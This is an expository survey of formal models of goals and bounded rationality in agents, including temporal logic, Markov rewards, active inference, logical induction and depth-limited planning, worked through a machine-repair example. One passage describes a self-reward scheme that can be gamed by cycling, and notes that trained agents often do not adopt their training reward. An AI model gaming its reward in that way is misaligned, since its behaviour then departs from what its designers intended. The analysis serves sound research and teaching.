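Let W stand for "the machine works". The formula ◇W has no deadline, so in a longer episode a repair at step 100 would satisfy it. "The machine works by step three" becomes ○W ∨ ○○W ∨ ○○○W, where ∨ means "or". Since a working machine stays working in this example, ○○○W alone is enough.

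Richens and colleagues combine such pieces into larger goals in two ways. A sequence ⟨φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ⟩ requires the agent to achieve its sub-goals in order. An either-or goal requires the agent to complete at least one of several sequences. The depth of a sequence is the number of its sub-goals, and the depth of an either-or goal is that of its deepest sequence. For example, "take a reading, then get the machine working" has depth 2.

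Their example is a maintenance robot that must either fix a faulty machine or alert an engineer. Fixing the machine takes N predetermined actions, each of which must have the right outcome, so this option has depth N. Alerting the engineer has depth 1, even if she is a thousand steps away, because depth counts sub-goals, not steps. If the repair is difficult, the robot may do better to look for the engineer.

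Richens and colleagues also use depth to define a limited agent precisely, with two numbers, a failure rate δ and a maximum depth n. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. The definition sets no requirement for deeper goals. For example, if δ = 0.1, n = 5, and the best policy achieves some goal of depth 4 with probability 0.80, the agent must achieve that goal with probability at least 0.72.

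An LTL formula can require a working machine and at most one reading, but it can't assign a penalty of 0.05 to a reading, because a course of events either satisfies the formula or doesn't.

### Putting a price on readings

A reward or a utility can charge for readings. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the state before the step, the action and the state after it, whereas a utility can depend on the whole course of events. The repair task looks like this in the four forms:

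| Form | The repair task |
|---|---|
| Target states | {working} |
| Temporal logic | ○W ∨ ○○W ∨ ○○○W |
| Reward | +1 for the step that makes the machine work, −0.05 for each reading of a faulty machine, 0 for anything else |
| Utility | 1 if the machine works at the end and 0 if not, minus 0.05 for each reading |

The form of the goal can change which policy is better. An agent that takes one reading and makes the repair it indicates gets the machine working with probability 0.80. Another agent always takes two readings. If they disagree, they cancel out, and the agent repairs fault A because it was more probable to begin with. When the fault is A, this policy fails only if both readings are wrong, so it succeeds with probability 0.96. When the fault is B, both readings must be right, which has probability 0.64. The machine therefore works with probability 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.832.

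If the goal is just that the machine works by step three, taking two readings is better than taking one. Under the utility, taking one reading is better, because it scores 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, while taking two scores 0.832 − 0.10 = 0.732.

The reward gives the same scores as the utility here because this utility is a sum over steps. Suppose instead that only the second reading lowered the score, by 0.05. A Markov reward would have to subtract the same amount for both readings, because the machine's state does not record earlier ones, whereas a utility function can depend on the number of readings.

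A reward machine also solves this problem. It is a small automaton that runs alongside the world, changes its internal state in response to events, and applies a different reward function to each change. Two internal states are enough here: "no reading yet" and "at least one reading taken", with a penalty for any reading taken in the second state.

A utility over courses of events covers the other three forms. A formula is a utility whose only values are 1 and 0, and a total reward also assigns a number to each course of events. The other forms have no simple ranking by expressiveness. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating a goal. They count one form as at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every finite environment.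 They prove that LTL and reward machines can each express a task that the other cannot. Some forms can express everything that the forms below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) instead ranks reward machines as less expressive than LTL, because they cannot express conditions on infinite sequences, such as returning to a charging station infinitely often. The two works probably reach different conclusions because they compare different things. A condition on events can be easy to express in LTL, but ranking policies may also require assigning numerical values to individual steps, which LTL cannot do.

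### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward the agent receives. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines this idea for Markov rewards. In its setup, a designer has a task in mind and chooses a reward for a learning agent to maximise. The designer can state the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. For each of these three types, the paper proves that some tasks in some environments cannot be expressed by any Markov reward.

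One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The reason is easier to see in their smaller example, which has two states and two actions. Bob passes through both states whatever he does, and Alice accepts only the two policies that take different actions in the two states.

1. Suppose that some Markov reward makes both acceptable policies optimal.
2. Then in the first state both actions are optimal, since each belongs to an optimal policy. The same is true in the second state.
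3. The reward for a step depends on that step alone, so Bob's choice in one state cannot affect which actions are best in the other.
4. Taking action 1 in both states is therefore optimal too, and Alice did not want that.

Tasks of this kind are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But Alice has to know which environment Bob will face, because a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them.

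In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions of finite histories. Four of their five axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, with the ordering condition split into completeness (any two distributions can be compared) and transitivity.

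The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is about putting an extra step t in front of two possible futures. It requires that this multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1, whatever the two futures are. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r and discount γ give them a utility of the form

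u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

If γ is always 1, the reward is a plain sum. An agent facing a coin toss between two futures is then indifferent to which one an extra step delays, even if one is much better than the other.

Alice's task breaks the fifth axiom. After action 1 she wants action 2, and after action 2 she wants action 1, so the previous action reverses her preference. Multiplying by a number from 0 to 1 can weaken or erase a preference but cannot reverse it. Including Bob's previous action in the state fixes the problem.

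Abel and colleagues gave a second kind of counterexample, in which an acceptable and an unacceptable policy differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues do not count preferring one of these policies as a goal, because both produce the same histories. That seems reasonable if goals are about what happens.

Goals that concern averages are harder to handle, and adding a record of the past to the state does not help. Suppose the agent should make success as likely as possible while taking at most one reading on average. The policy with one reading meets the limit and the policy with two doesn't, so the agent prefers the first. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent follows its policy or repairs for fault A without taking a reading. Both policies then meet the limit, averaging 0.5 readings and 1 reading. The agent now prefers the two-reading policy, because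 it succeeds with probability 0.716 against 0.70. Mixing both policies with the same alternative has reversed the preference, which violates independence. No utility function, and therefore no reward, can express this goal. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. A limit on each single run would not cause this problem, since a utility function can give a very low number to any run that exceeds it.

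*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that the goals of living things break the axioms in just this way, because an organism must meet minimum levels of several needs rather than maximise a single sum. As an objection to the reward hypothesis in general, this is weaker than it first appears, because it depends on the minimum applying to averages. An animal starves in a particular winter, and a utility over courses of events can express a minimum that the animal must meet in every life.

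*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which Markovian rewards can express tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Bowling and colleagues illustrate risk sensitivity with an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If it dislikes variation in its total enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so its best action depends on the past.

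### The designer's goal and the agent's

Alice's task and Bob's reward are different things. Russell and Subramanian put the utility function outside the agent. The designer uses it to score the program's behaviour, and the program need not contain it. For the broken machine, a program can be just the rule "take a reading and repair for the fault it shows". This program scores 0.75, although nothing in it represents a working machine or the penalty for taking a reading.

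Other agents receive their goal as an input. The agents that Richens and colleagues study take a history and a goal formula and return an action, so the same agent can pursue many goals. In the database worlds of Jeong and colleagues, the agent receives its goal as a sentence, but the designers score the agent by the final table. An agent that misunderstands the sentence can achieve the goal as it understood it and still fail.

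Designers may also observe things that the agent cannot. Bowling and colleagues therefore also prove a version of their result in which the designer computes the reward from her own observations. In the machine example, she could test the machine after the repair and score the agent on that test, even if the agent sees only the readings.

Abel and colleagues point out that a reward defines the task and can also guide the agent while it learns. This guidance can interfere with the task. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours. To stay motivated, she rewards herself on every day that she runs faster than the day before. She can collect the most reward by repeatedly getting slower and then faster again. To avoid this, she must also penalise herself for getting slower, so that the gains and losses around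 such a cycle cancel out. Andrew Ng and colleagues had earlier established the general form that such extra rewards must have to leave the best behaviour unchanged.

Even a well-designed reward does not determine which goal a trained agent will have. Levine (2026) warns in *Math for AI Safety* that an agent often does not adopt its training reward as its utility function, especially when it is used in an environment different from the one it was trained in. A designer who knows the training reward may therefore still have to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour, and many different goals may fit that behaviour.

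### A goal as a probability distribution

Levine compares two mathematical models of an agent. The first, from economics, is a utility maximiser. The second, from theoretical neuroscience, is an active predictor that acts to make its observations match the ones it wants. Both represent the world as a POMDP.

In place of a utility function, the active predictor has a goal distribution g, a probability distribution over observations that is high for those it would like to receive. The surprise of an observation x is −log g(x), which is large when g(x) is small. The agent then chooses a policy π with a low expected free energy:

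F(π) = Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ ; xₜ)

The first sum is the expected surprise of the observations at each step t, measured under the goal distribution. The second is the information that the agent expects each observation xₜ to give about the hidden state zₜ. Levine's example is a creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37 degrees. Being cold is surprising under that distribution, so the creature puts on a coat.

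The first sum alone can be expressed as a utility. If u is the sum of log g(xₜ) over the steps, then minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected u. Conversely, any bounded utility on single observations equals the logarithm of a goal distribution plus a constant. For example, if a final observation shows whether the broken machine works, utilities of 1 for "works" and 0 for "doesn't work" correspond to goal probabilities of roughly 0.73 and 0.27, because the natural logarithm of 0.73 ÷ 0.27 is about 1.

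A goal distribution scores observations one at a time, as a reward does, so it can express less than a utility over whole courses of events. For example, it cannot express the goal of getting approval before payment unless some observation shows which came first.

The real difference is the information term. A utility maximiser values information only for the better decisions it makes possible. Suppose an agent can wait or take readings but cannot repair the machine. A utility maximiser will take no readings, because each lowers utility by 0.05 and none can improve its decisions. An active predictor will take at least one, because the first reading provides about 0.19 units of information about the fault (again using natural logarithms), which outweighs the 0.05 loss.

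Levine describes the information term as a substitute for planning that takes less computation, because the agent can value an observation without working out what it would later do with it. This helps an agent with limited resources, but it can also lead the agent to sacrifice success for useless knowledge. The information term also makes the size of the utilities matter. Doubling every utility makes no difference to a utility maximiser, but it changes an active predictor's goal distribution from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.88 and 0.12, and makes the agent less willing to sacrifice success for information.

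Because resources are limited, the active predictor also approximates Bayes' rule. Applying the rule exactly requires a sum over all possible states, which can be far too many. The active predictor instead chooses the belief closest to the exact answer within a restricted family of simple beliefs. If the family contains every possible belief, this gives the same answer as Bayes' rule.

A well-known objection to the second picture is that an agent that wants to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. This would follow if the agent measured surprise against its own predictions. Levine gives the standard replies that the agent measures surprise against what it wants to observe, and that it also values information, which a dark room does not provide.

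### Are preferences the right form for goals?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to using preferences and utilities to describe what people want and what AI systems should do for them. In their view, people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as whether an action would be kind or fair, and a ranking of outcomes leaves these out. A utility function also assumes that any two outcomes can be compared, but some values may have no common measure.

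They also deny that rational agents must maximise expected utility, and add that expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable, so an agent with terrible aims can satisfy every axiom. They would therefore judge an AI assistant by standards suited to its role and agreed among the people it affects, not by how well it satisfies anybody's preferences.

Part of their case is the psychological evidence that people satisfice, respond to how a choice is worded and misjudge high and low probabilities. This shows that people are poor maximisers, but it is weak evidence about the form of their goals. Bowling and colleagues answer similar findings by distinguishing a goal from people's behaviour in pursuing it. Someone who misjudges the odds that a repair will succeed may still simply want the machine to work.

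Abel and Ho provide the best reply to the rest of the objection, although they did not intend it as a reply. They distinguish a goal's syntax, the form in which an agent represents it, from its semantics, what it means for behaviour. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" differ in syntax but rank a person's options in much the same way. The second may be easier to plan with, because thinking of one dish to cook is easier than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid. They conjecture that any account of goals that relates to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference relation. Reasons and values could then be part of how a person represents a goal, while the preference relation captures what they imply for her choices.

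The preference relation need not be complete. Robert Aumann studied utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962. Someone who cannot compare justice with mercy can still have preferences, but they will be incomplete and no single utility function will represent them.

This reply defends preferences better than it defends utilities, and it does not address which preferences are acceptable. It also works less well for limited agents. Two people may rank all their current options identically but for different reasons, and then disagree as soon as they learn something new. Preferences covering every situation each person might ever face could capture this difference, but no limited agent could store them all. Such an agent needs a compact way to work out new preferences, and reasons and values may provide one.

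Narrow tasks leave less to dispute. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned reward functions when people are willing to weigh their values on a single scale. A workshop that charges 0.05 for a reading has already put its values on such a scale.

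## Incomplete knowledge: uncertainty, unawareness and unfinished reasoning

An agent with a clear goal can still choose badly because of what it doesn't know. It may be uncertain which state the world is in. It may be unaware of a state, which means it has no concept of that state. Or it may have all the facts it needs but not have worked out yet what follows from them. Observation reduces uncertainty, but an unaware agent needs a new concept, and an agent with unfinished reasoning just needs more time to think.

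*On Games and Computation* (Kuusisto, 2019) divides an agent into two functions, which help to show where each kind of incomplete knowledge arises. A perception map takes the actual world and returns a mental model of it, which may be partial or false. A decision map takes the mental model and returns an action, within the limits of the agent's reasoning. An uncertain agent's mental model contains several candidate worlds, including the true one, while an unaware agent's model omits the true one. An agent with unfinished reasoning may have a complete model, but its decision map is limited.

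### What one reading tells the agent

Probability theory handles uncertainty well. In the broken-machine example, the agent starts with probability 0.6 for fault A and 0.4 for fault B, and a reading is correct with probability 0.8. That gives four possible combinations of fault and reading:

| | Reading "A" | Reading "B" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault A | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.60 |
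| Fault B | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

Bayes' rule divides each entry by the total of its column. After reading "A", the probability of fault A is 0.48 ÷ 0.56 = 0.857. After reading "B", the probability of fault B is 0.32 ÷ 0.44 = 0.727, which is lower because fault B was less probable before the reading.

After either reading, the agent does best to repair the fault indicated. It then succeeds with probability 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80, compared with 0.60 without a reading. The whole improvement comes from the "B" column, because after reading "A" the agent makes the repair it would have made anyway. After reading "B" it switches repairs, so that column contributes 0.32 to the probability of success instead of 0.12.

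This calculation assumes that the agent's list of states is complete and that applying Bayes' rule takes no time. Unawareness violates the first assumption, and unfinished reasoning violates the second.

### When the true state is missing

Suppose nobody has told the agent that fault B exists. It gives fault A probability 1, immediately makes the repair for fault A and expects to score 1.00, but it scores 0.60 on average.

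Readings would not help this agent, because fault B is not among the states it considers. After reading "B", it is still certain of fault A and attributes the reading to instrument error. Two "B" readings in a row have probability 0.04 in its model but 0.28 in the actual world, so over many machines the agent could notice that such pairs occur seven times as often as it expects. It would then know that something is wrong with its model, but not that there is a second fault or how to repair it.

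An agent that gives fault B probability 0 has considered it and ruled it out, whereas an agent that is unaware of fault B has no opinion about it and doesn't know that it is missing anything. Adding a catch-all state, "some other fault", with a small probability is a partial remedy for unawareness. It makes the agent more cautious, but the catch-all comes with no observation rule and no repair, so someone still has to decide how likely a "B" reading is if the machine has a fault nobody has thought of.

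Certainty causes another problem when an observation contradicts it. If readings were always correct, a "B" reading would have probability 0 in the unaware agent's model, and Bayes' rule would require dividing 0 by 0. Theories of belief revision cover cases like this. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. She infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal. When she learns that it is in Brazil, she has to give up at least one of her three original beliefs.

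The dominant theory, published by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson in 1985 and known as AGM, sets out conditions that a rational revision must meet. Which old belief the agent should give up depends on how firmly it holds each one, but Almeida and Casals note that the theory gives little guidance on where that ordering comes from. Exact revision is also generally co-NP-complete, meaning that in the worst case it is as hard as checking that a logical formula can never be true, which has no known efficient general method. Almeida and Casals think that AI programs from the 1970s and 1980s, written before the theory and with computational limits in mind, may still hold useful lessons for implementing it.

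The standard theory of belief revision works in a fixed language. It can help an agent that understands the sentence "the machine has fault B" and wrongly denies it, but it cannot add that sentence to the language of an agent that lacks it.

### Logical omniscience

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, explain unfinished reasoning with the example of a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. If the output depends on a coin toss that we did not see, more thinking won't help, and we have to look at the coin. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even, there is nothing to observe, and we could find the answer by thinking for longer.

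The same problem can arise with the broken machine. Suppose the machine keeps an error log from which the fault can be calculated. The agent has read the log, but the calculation takes more than three steps. Although the agent has enough information to identify the fault, it is no better able to choose a repair than an agent that never saw the log.

The standard formal model of knowledge has no room for this situation. In the model, which goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka in 1962, an agent knows a sentence if the sentence is true in every world that the agent considers possible. It follows in a few lines that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows:

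1. Suppose that the agent knows φ, and that ψ follows logically from φ.
2. Then φ is true in every world the agent considers possible.
3. Every possible world obeys the laws of logic, so ψ is true wherever φ is true.
4. So ψ is true in every world the agent considers possible, and the agent knows ψ.

This property is called logical omniscience. In this model, anyone who knows the rules of chess also knows whether White can force a win.

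Replacing knowledge with probability does not help. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose it is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, since φ holds in every consistent world. Probability theory requires that a claim be at least as probable as anything that implies it. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, its probability must be 0 by the same reasoning. An agent that gives φ a probability of 10 percent violates probability theory, even though 10 percent seems sensible for anyone who hasn't computed the digit.

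### Awareness sets

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a repair in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1988). They keep Hintikka's possible-worlds definition of belief but call it implicit belief. They also give the agent a set of sentences in each world, called its awareness set. The agent explicitly believes a sentence if it implicitly believes the sentence and the sentence is in its awareness set.

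This blocks the argument for omniscience at the last step. If φ is in the set and ψ is not, the agent can explicitly believe φ without explicitly believing ψ, even though ψ follows from φ.

Awareness sets can represent both unawareness and unfinished reasoning, but the two require different sets. To model an agent that has never heard of fault B, we leave every sentence that mentions fault B out of the set. The agent then has no explicit belief that the machine has fault B, that it doesn't, or that the question is open. But if the set contains every sentence the agent has the concepts to form, the agent is still logically omniscient about everything it can express. An agent that has read the error log and has the concept of fault A would know at once whether the machine has fault A. To model the unfinished calculation, the set must contain only the sentences whose truth the agent can work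 out in the time available.

One objection to this definition is that the set lists what the agent believes without modelling how the agent reached those beliefs or how long this took. The definition even allows an agent to believe "φ and ψ" without believing "ψ and φ". Adding conditions on the set can rule out such cases, but each condition restores some of the agent's omniscience.

A designer can use an awareness set to record precisely what a program has and has not concluded. The objection matters more for an agent that must repair the machine before finishing its calculation, because the agent needs to know how probable each fault is in the meantime, and an awareness set does not provide those probabilities.

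### The cost of answering only when certain

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that an agent that uses no probabilities, states only what it has proved, and otherwise answers "don't know" must leave some easy questions unanswered. These questions are about whether a given program stops within T steps. The proof assumes that the agent is deterministic and never gives a wrong answer, and that people may rely on it never being wrong.

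To see why, consider a program that queries the system about whether the program itself will stop. It stops immediately if the answer is "does not stop" and runs for ever on any other answer.

- If the system answers "does not stop" in good time, the program stops and the answer was wrong.
- If the system answers "stops", the program runs for ever and the answer was wrong.
- So the system must either answer "don't know" or take almost all of the T steps.

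In either case the program does not stop within T steps. A person who trusts the system can prove this in a few lines, however large T is. Her only advantage is that she can assume the system is never wrong. If the system reasoned from the same assumption and answered quickly, it would make itself wrong.

Levine describes a related weakness in FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Versions with a limited budget either find the proof in time or fail to, without distinguishing an opponent that will probably cooperate from one that probably won't. Levine suggests using logical induction to let such an agent gain confidence gradually while it is still searching for a proof.

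### Logical induction

A traditional argument for obeying the laws of probability is that an agent who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. No limited agent can meet this standard in full, because spotting every Dutch book requires logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the standard so that the agent only has to withstand betting strategies that a computer can work out efficiently.

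"Logical Induction" treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the agent gives a sentence probability 0.3 on day n, anyone may buy or sell shares in it that day for 30 cents each. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction produces theorems. For example, by day n it might have produced every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

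A trader is a program that reads the prices each day and places orders. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed amount under any of these assignments but can rise without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

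Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50 by then. From then on every share is worth a dollar, so the trader has gained 50 cents on each share and gains another 50 cents every day. The trader exploits these prices, so a logical inductor cannot set them.

A trader can also profit from sentences nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose that neither φ nor ψ has a proof, but "φ or ψ" does. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents pays $5 for holdings worth at least $10. The agent's prices for undecidable sentences must therefore be consistent with one another too.

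Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm lists all efficiently computable traders, gives each a budget, and combines them into one trader, giving less weight to those later on the list. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so this trader can never gain more than a dollar in total.

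Such prices always exist because the definition allows only traders whose orders change continuously with the price. Otherwise a trader could exploit a sentence such as "my price is below 50 cents". The sentence is true if its price is below 50 cents and false otherwise, so a trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at any other price would always profit. If the trader has to shift gradually from buying to selling as the price rises, there is a price in between at which it does not trade.

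If no efficient trader exploits the prices, then in the limit they form a consistent probability distribution, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. The prices can also become accurate long before the proofs appear. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general, and its running time might grow rapidly with the size of the input. The agent could confirm the pattern for the nth input only by running the program, but a logical inductor learns to give the nth case a probability close to 1 by day n, perhaps centuries before the run would finish. It also learns to give the three outputs probabilities that add up to about 1.

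If digits of pi are too far out to compute in time and no efficient method can predict them better than chance, the agent's probability for "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 percent for later and later digits. If the price kept returning to 15 cents, a trader could sell a share each time, receiving 15 cents and paying out an average of 10. It could earn unlimited profit if it kept its bets small enough to survive a run of 7s. When the agent computes a digit, the price of the sentence about it moves to 0 or 1.

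The limit on traders' computing time is adjustable. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, notes that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. With a stricter limit, an inductor can run faster but misses more patterns.

### A bet on a distant digit of pi

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not choose actions. Combining it with expected utility to choose actions runs into the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent has to work out the results of actions it will not take. Making the agent occasionally choose at random avoids this problem, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do not think that rationality should require this. Their alternative judges an agent only by the rewards it actually receives.

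Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 0.6 or a bet that pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Under classical decision theory, the agent should compute the digit and take whichever option pays more, but computing it is probably impossible. If nobody can predict the digit better than a coin toss, it seems rational to take the 0.6, and a theory of bounded rationality ought to explain why.

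Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that faces a long series of such choices. In round t, it can take a sure reward xₜ, which varies from round to round, or a bet that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi. The agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. A hypothesis likewise recommends an option and promises a reward in every round. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

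- No overestimation: in the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have evidence for rejecting it. The agent tests a hypothesis by doing what it recommends. The sum of the rewards minus the promises over these tests is the hypothesis's record, and for a hypothesis that the agent goes on rejecting, this record must fall without limit.

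Roughly, the agent keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis that predicts a better result, and follows those whose predictions come true. Neither condition is enough by itself. For example, an agent that always takes the bet and alternates between estimates of 0 and 1 does not overestimate, since its estimates average 0.5, but it passes up many sure rewards above 0.5.

Together, the conditions determine how the agent must bet:

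1. One hypothesis recommends the sure reward and promises exactly xₜ. It always keeps its promise, so its record stays at 0. The agent can reject it only finitely often, and from some round on its estimates must be at least xₜ.
2. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. The bet pays 0.5 on average, so its record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same is true for 0.499 and so on, so in the limit they must be at least 0.5.
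3. The agent's estimates are therefore at least the larger of xₜ and 0.5. Because it must not overestimate, its average reward has to be that high as well.
4. If it cannot predict the digits, the only way to earn this much is to take the bet when xₜ is below 0.5 and the sure reward when xₜ is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

When the sure reward is 0.6, the agent learns to take it. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and predicts a reward of 0.9 does not change this, because its record falls by about 0.4 per test, so the agent may keep rejecting it.

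The theory also applies to a problem that no logically omniscient agent can solve. One option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would know its own choice, and the option it didn't choose would then be better. A boundedly rational inductive agent, which does not try to predict itself, finds that the second option gives 0 whenever it is chosen, and learns to choose the first almost always.

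Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to an unlimited amount, so even one with little wealth gets tested again.

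The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. If a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, it could always recommend a different option and predict a higher reward for it. The agent would then never test the hypothesis and would have no evidence for rejecting it.

The theory is narrower than planning because it considers only the reward of the current round, not the consequences for later rounds. An agent that treated each step of the broken-machine task as a round would never learn to take a reading, because within its own step a reading only lowers the score by 0.05. Treating each machine as a single round and each policy as an option avoids this problem. Suppose a workshop sends the agent a new machine every day. The policy of taking one reading scores 0.75 on average, so if a hypothesis recommends that policy and promises a score of 0.74, the average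 score will meet the promise. After the scores are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the theory implies that the agent will eventually average at least the equivalent of 0.75, even if nobody tells it how common each fault is or how reliable the readings are.

But the agent tests a hypothesis by acting on it, and some of these tests will wreck machines. The workshop can absorb these losses. If one wrong action ended all future rewards, an agent that took it would still meet both conditions, because its estimates of 0 would be correct from then on. Like the assumption that a world is communicating, the standard is much more reasonable where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

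### Guarantees only in the limit

Both theories describe long-run behavior and place no requirement on any particular day. A logical inductor could give "1 + 1 = 2" a probability of 5 percent for the first million days, and a boundedly rational inductive agent could take every bad bet for a million rounds. Neither theory specifies what an agent should do when it has one machine, three steps and an unfinished calculation.

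No general guarantee of speed is possible for logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can give, for every theorem, the time after which the theorem's probability stays above a given level. With such a function, one could decide whether any sentence is a theorem, which no algorithm can do for arithmetic. One could search for a proof while checking whether the sentence's probability is still too low after the given time, because the probability of a sentence that is not a theorem always ends up some distance below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their own algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses its resources inefficiently and has no method for choosing what to reason about.

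Oesterheld and colleagues likewise say that no theory can tell an agent how best to spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. When two agents that meet their standard play a game against each other, they can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, including cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a stronger version of the standard could also make an agent's estimates fit together logically, as a logical inductor's prices do.

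Other researchers have tried to extend the range of questions that an agent can bet on. A bet on a digit of pi pays out once somebody computes the digit. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) observes that earlier decision problems involving logical questions all had to pay out at a fixed point in time like this, and considers sentences that no finite amount of checking can settle. Approximating such a sentence by checking it over larger and larger ranges of numbers can fail completely. For example, "Some number is at least as large as every number" is true in every finite range but false for the numbers as a whole.

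The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no computable method of prediction, however much it is improved, can learn every computable pattern, because anyone who has the method can use it to compute a sequence for which its predictions are always wrong. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) presents further results on the limits of computable inductive logics. This kind of limit is built into logical induction and bounded inductive rationality, which protect an agent only against traders and hypotheses with less computing power than the agent itself.

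## Limited planning: search depth, the cost of deliberation and commitment

An agent that doesn't have the resources to compute the best policy in a POMDP has to stop planning before the computation is complete. It also has to decide how long to think before it acts and how often to reconsider a plan it has already made.

### Looking a few steps ahead

A depth-limited planner looks d steps ahead, acts, and plans again. At every step it does the following:

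1. Starting from its current belief, it applies the recipe as though the episode ended after d steps.
2. It takes the first action of the best plan and discards the rest.
3. It observes the result, updates its belief and returns to step 1.

A planner that looks d steps ahead plans to the end of the episode if fewer than d steps remain. With three actions and two observations, a planner that looks four steps ahead considers 216 histories at the deepest level, and repeats this at every step. Planning a hundred-step episode in full would involve about 10⁷⁷ histories at that level.

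On the broken machine, a one-step planner compares only immediate results. A reading's only immediate effect is to lower the score by 0.05, so the planner repairs for fault A at once and scores 0.60. A two-step planner that may take one reading takes it first, because it calculates that doing so gives 0.75.

Planning again matters if the agent may take two readings. After an "A", another reading could not change the repair, so the two-step planner repairs immediately. After a "B", it gives fault B a probability of 0.727. Another reading would raise its chance of success to 0.80, a gain larger than the 0.05 deducted for each reading, so the planner reads again. Overall, it succeeds with probability 0.832 and takes 1.44 readings on average, for a score of 0.76. A planner that looked all three steps ahead would do the same.

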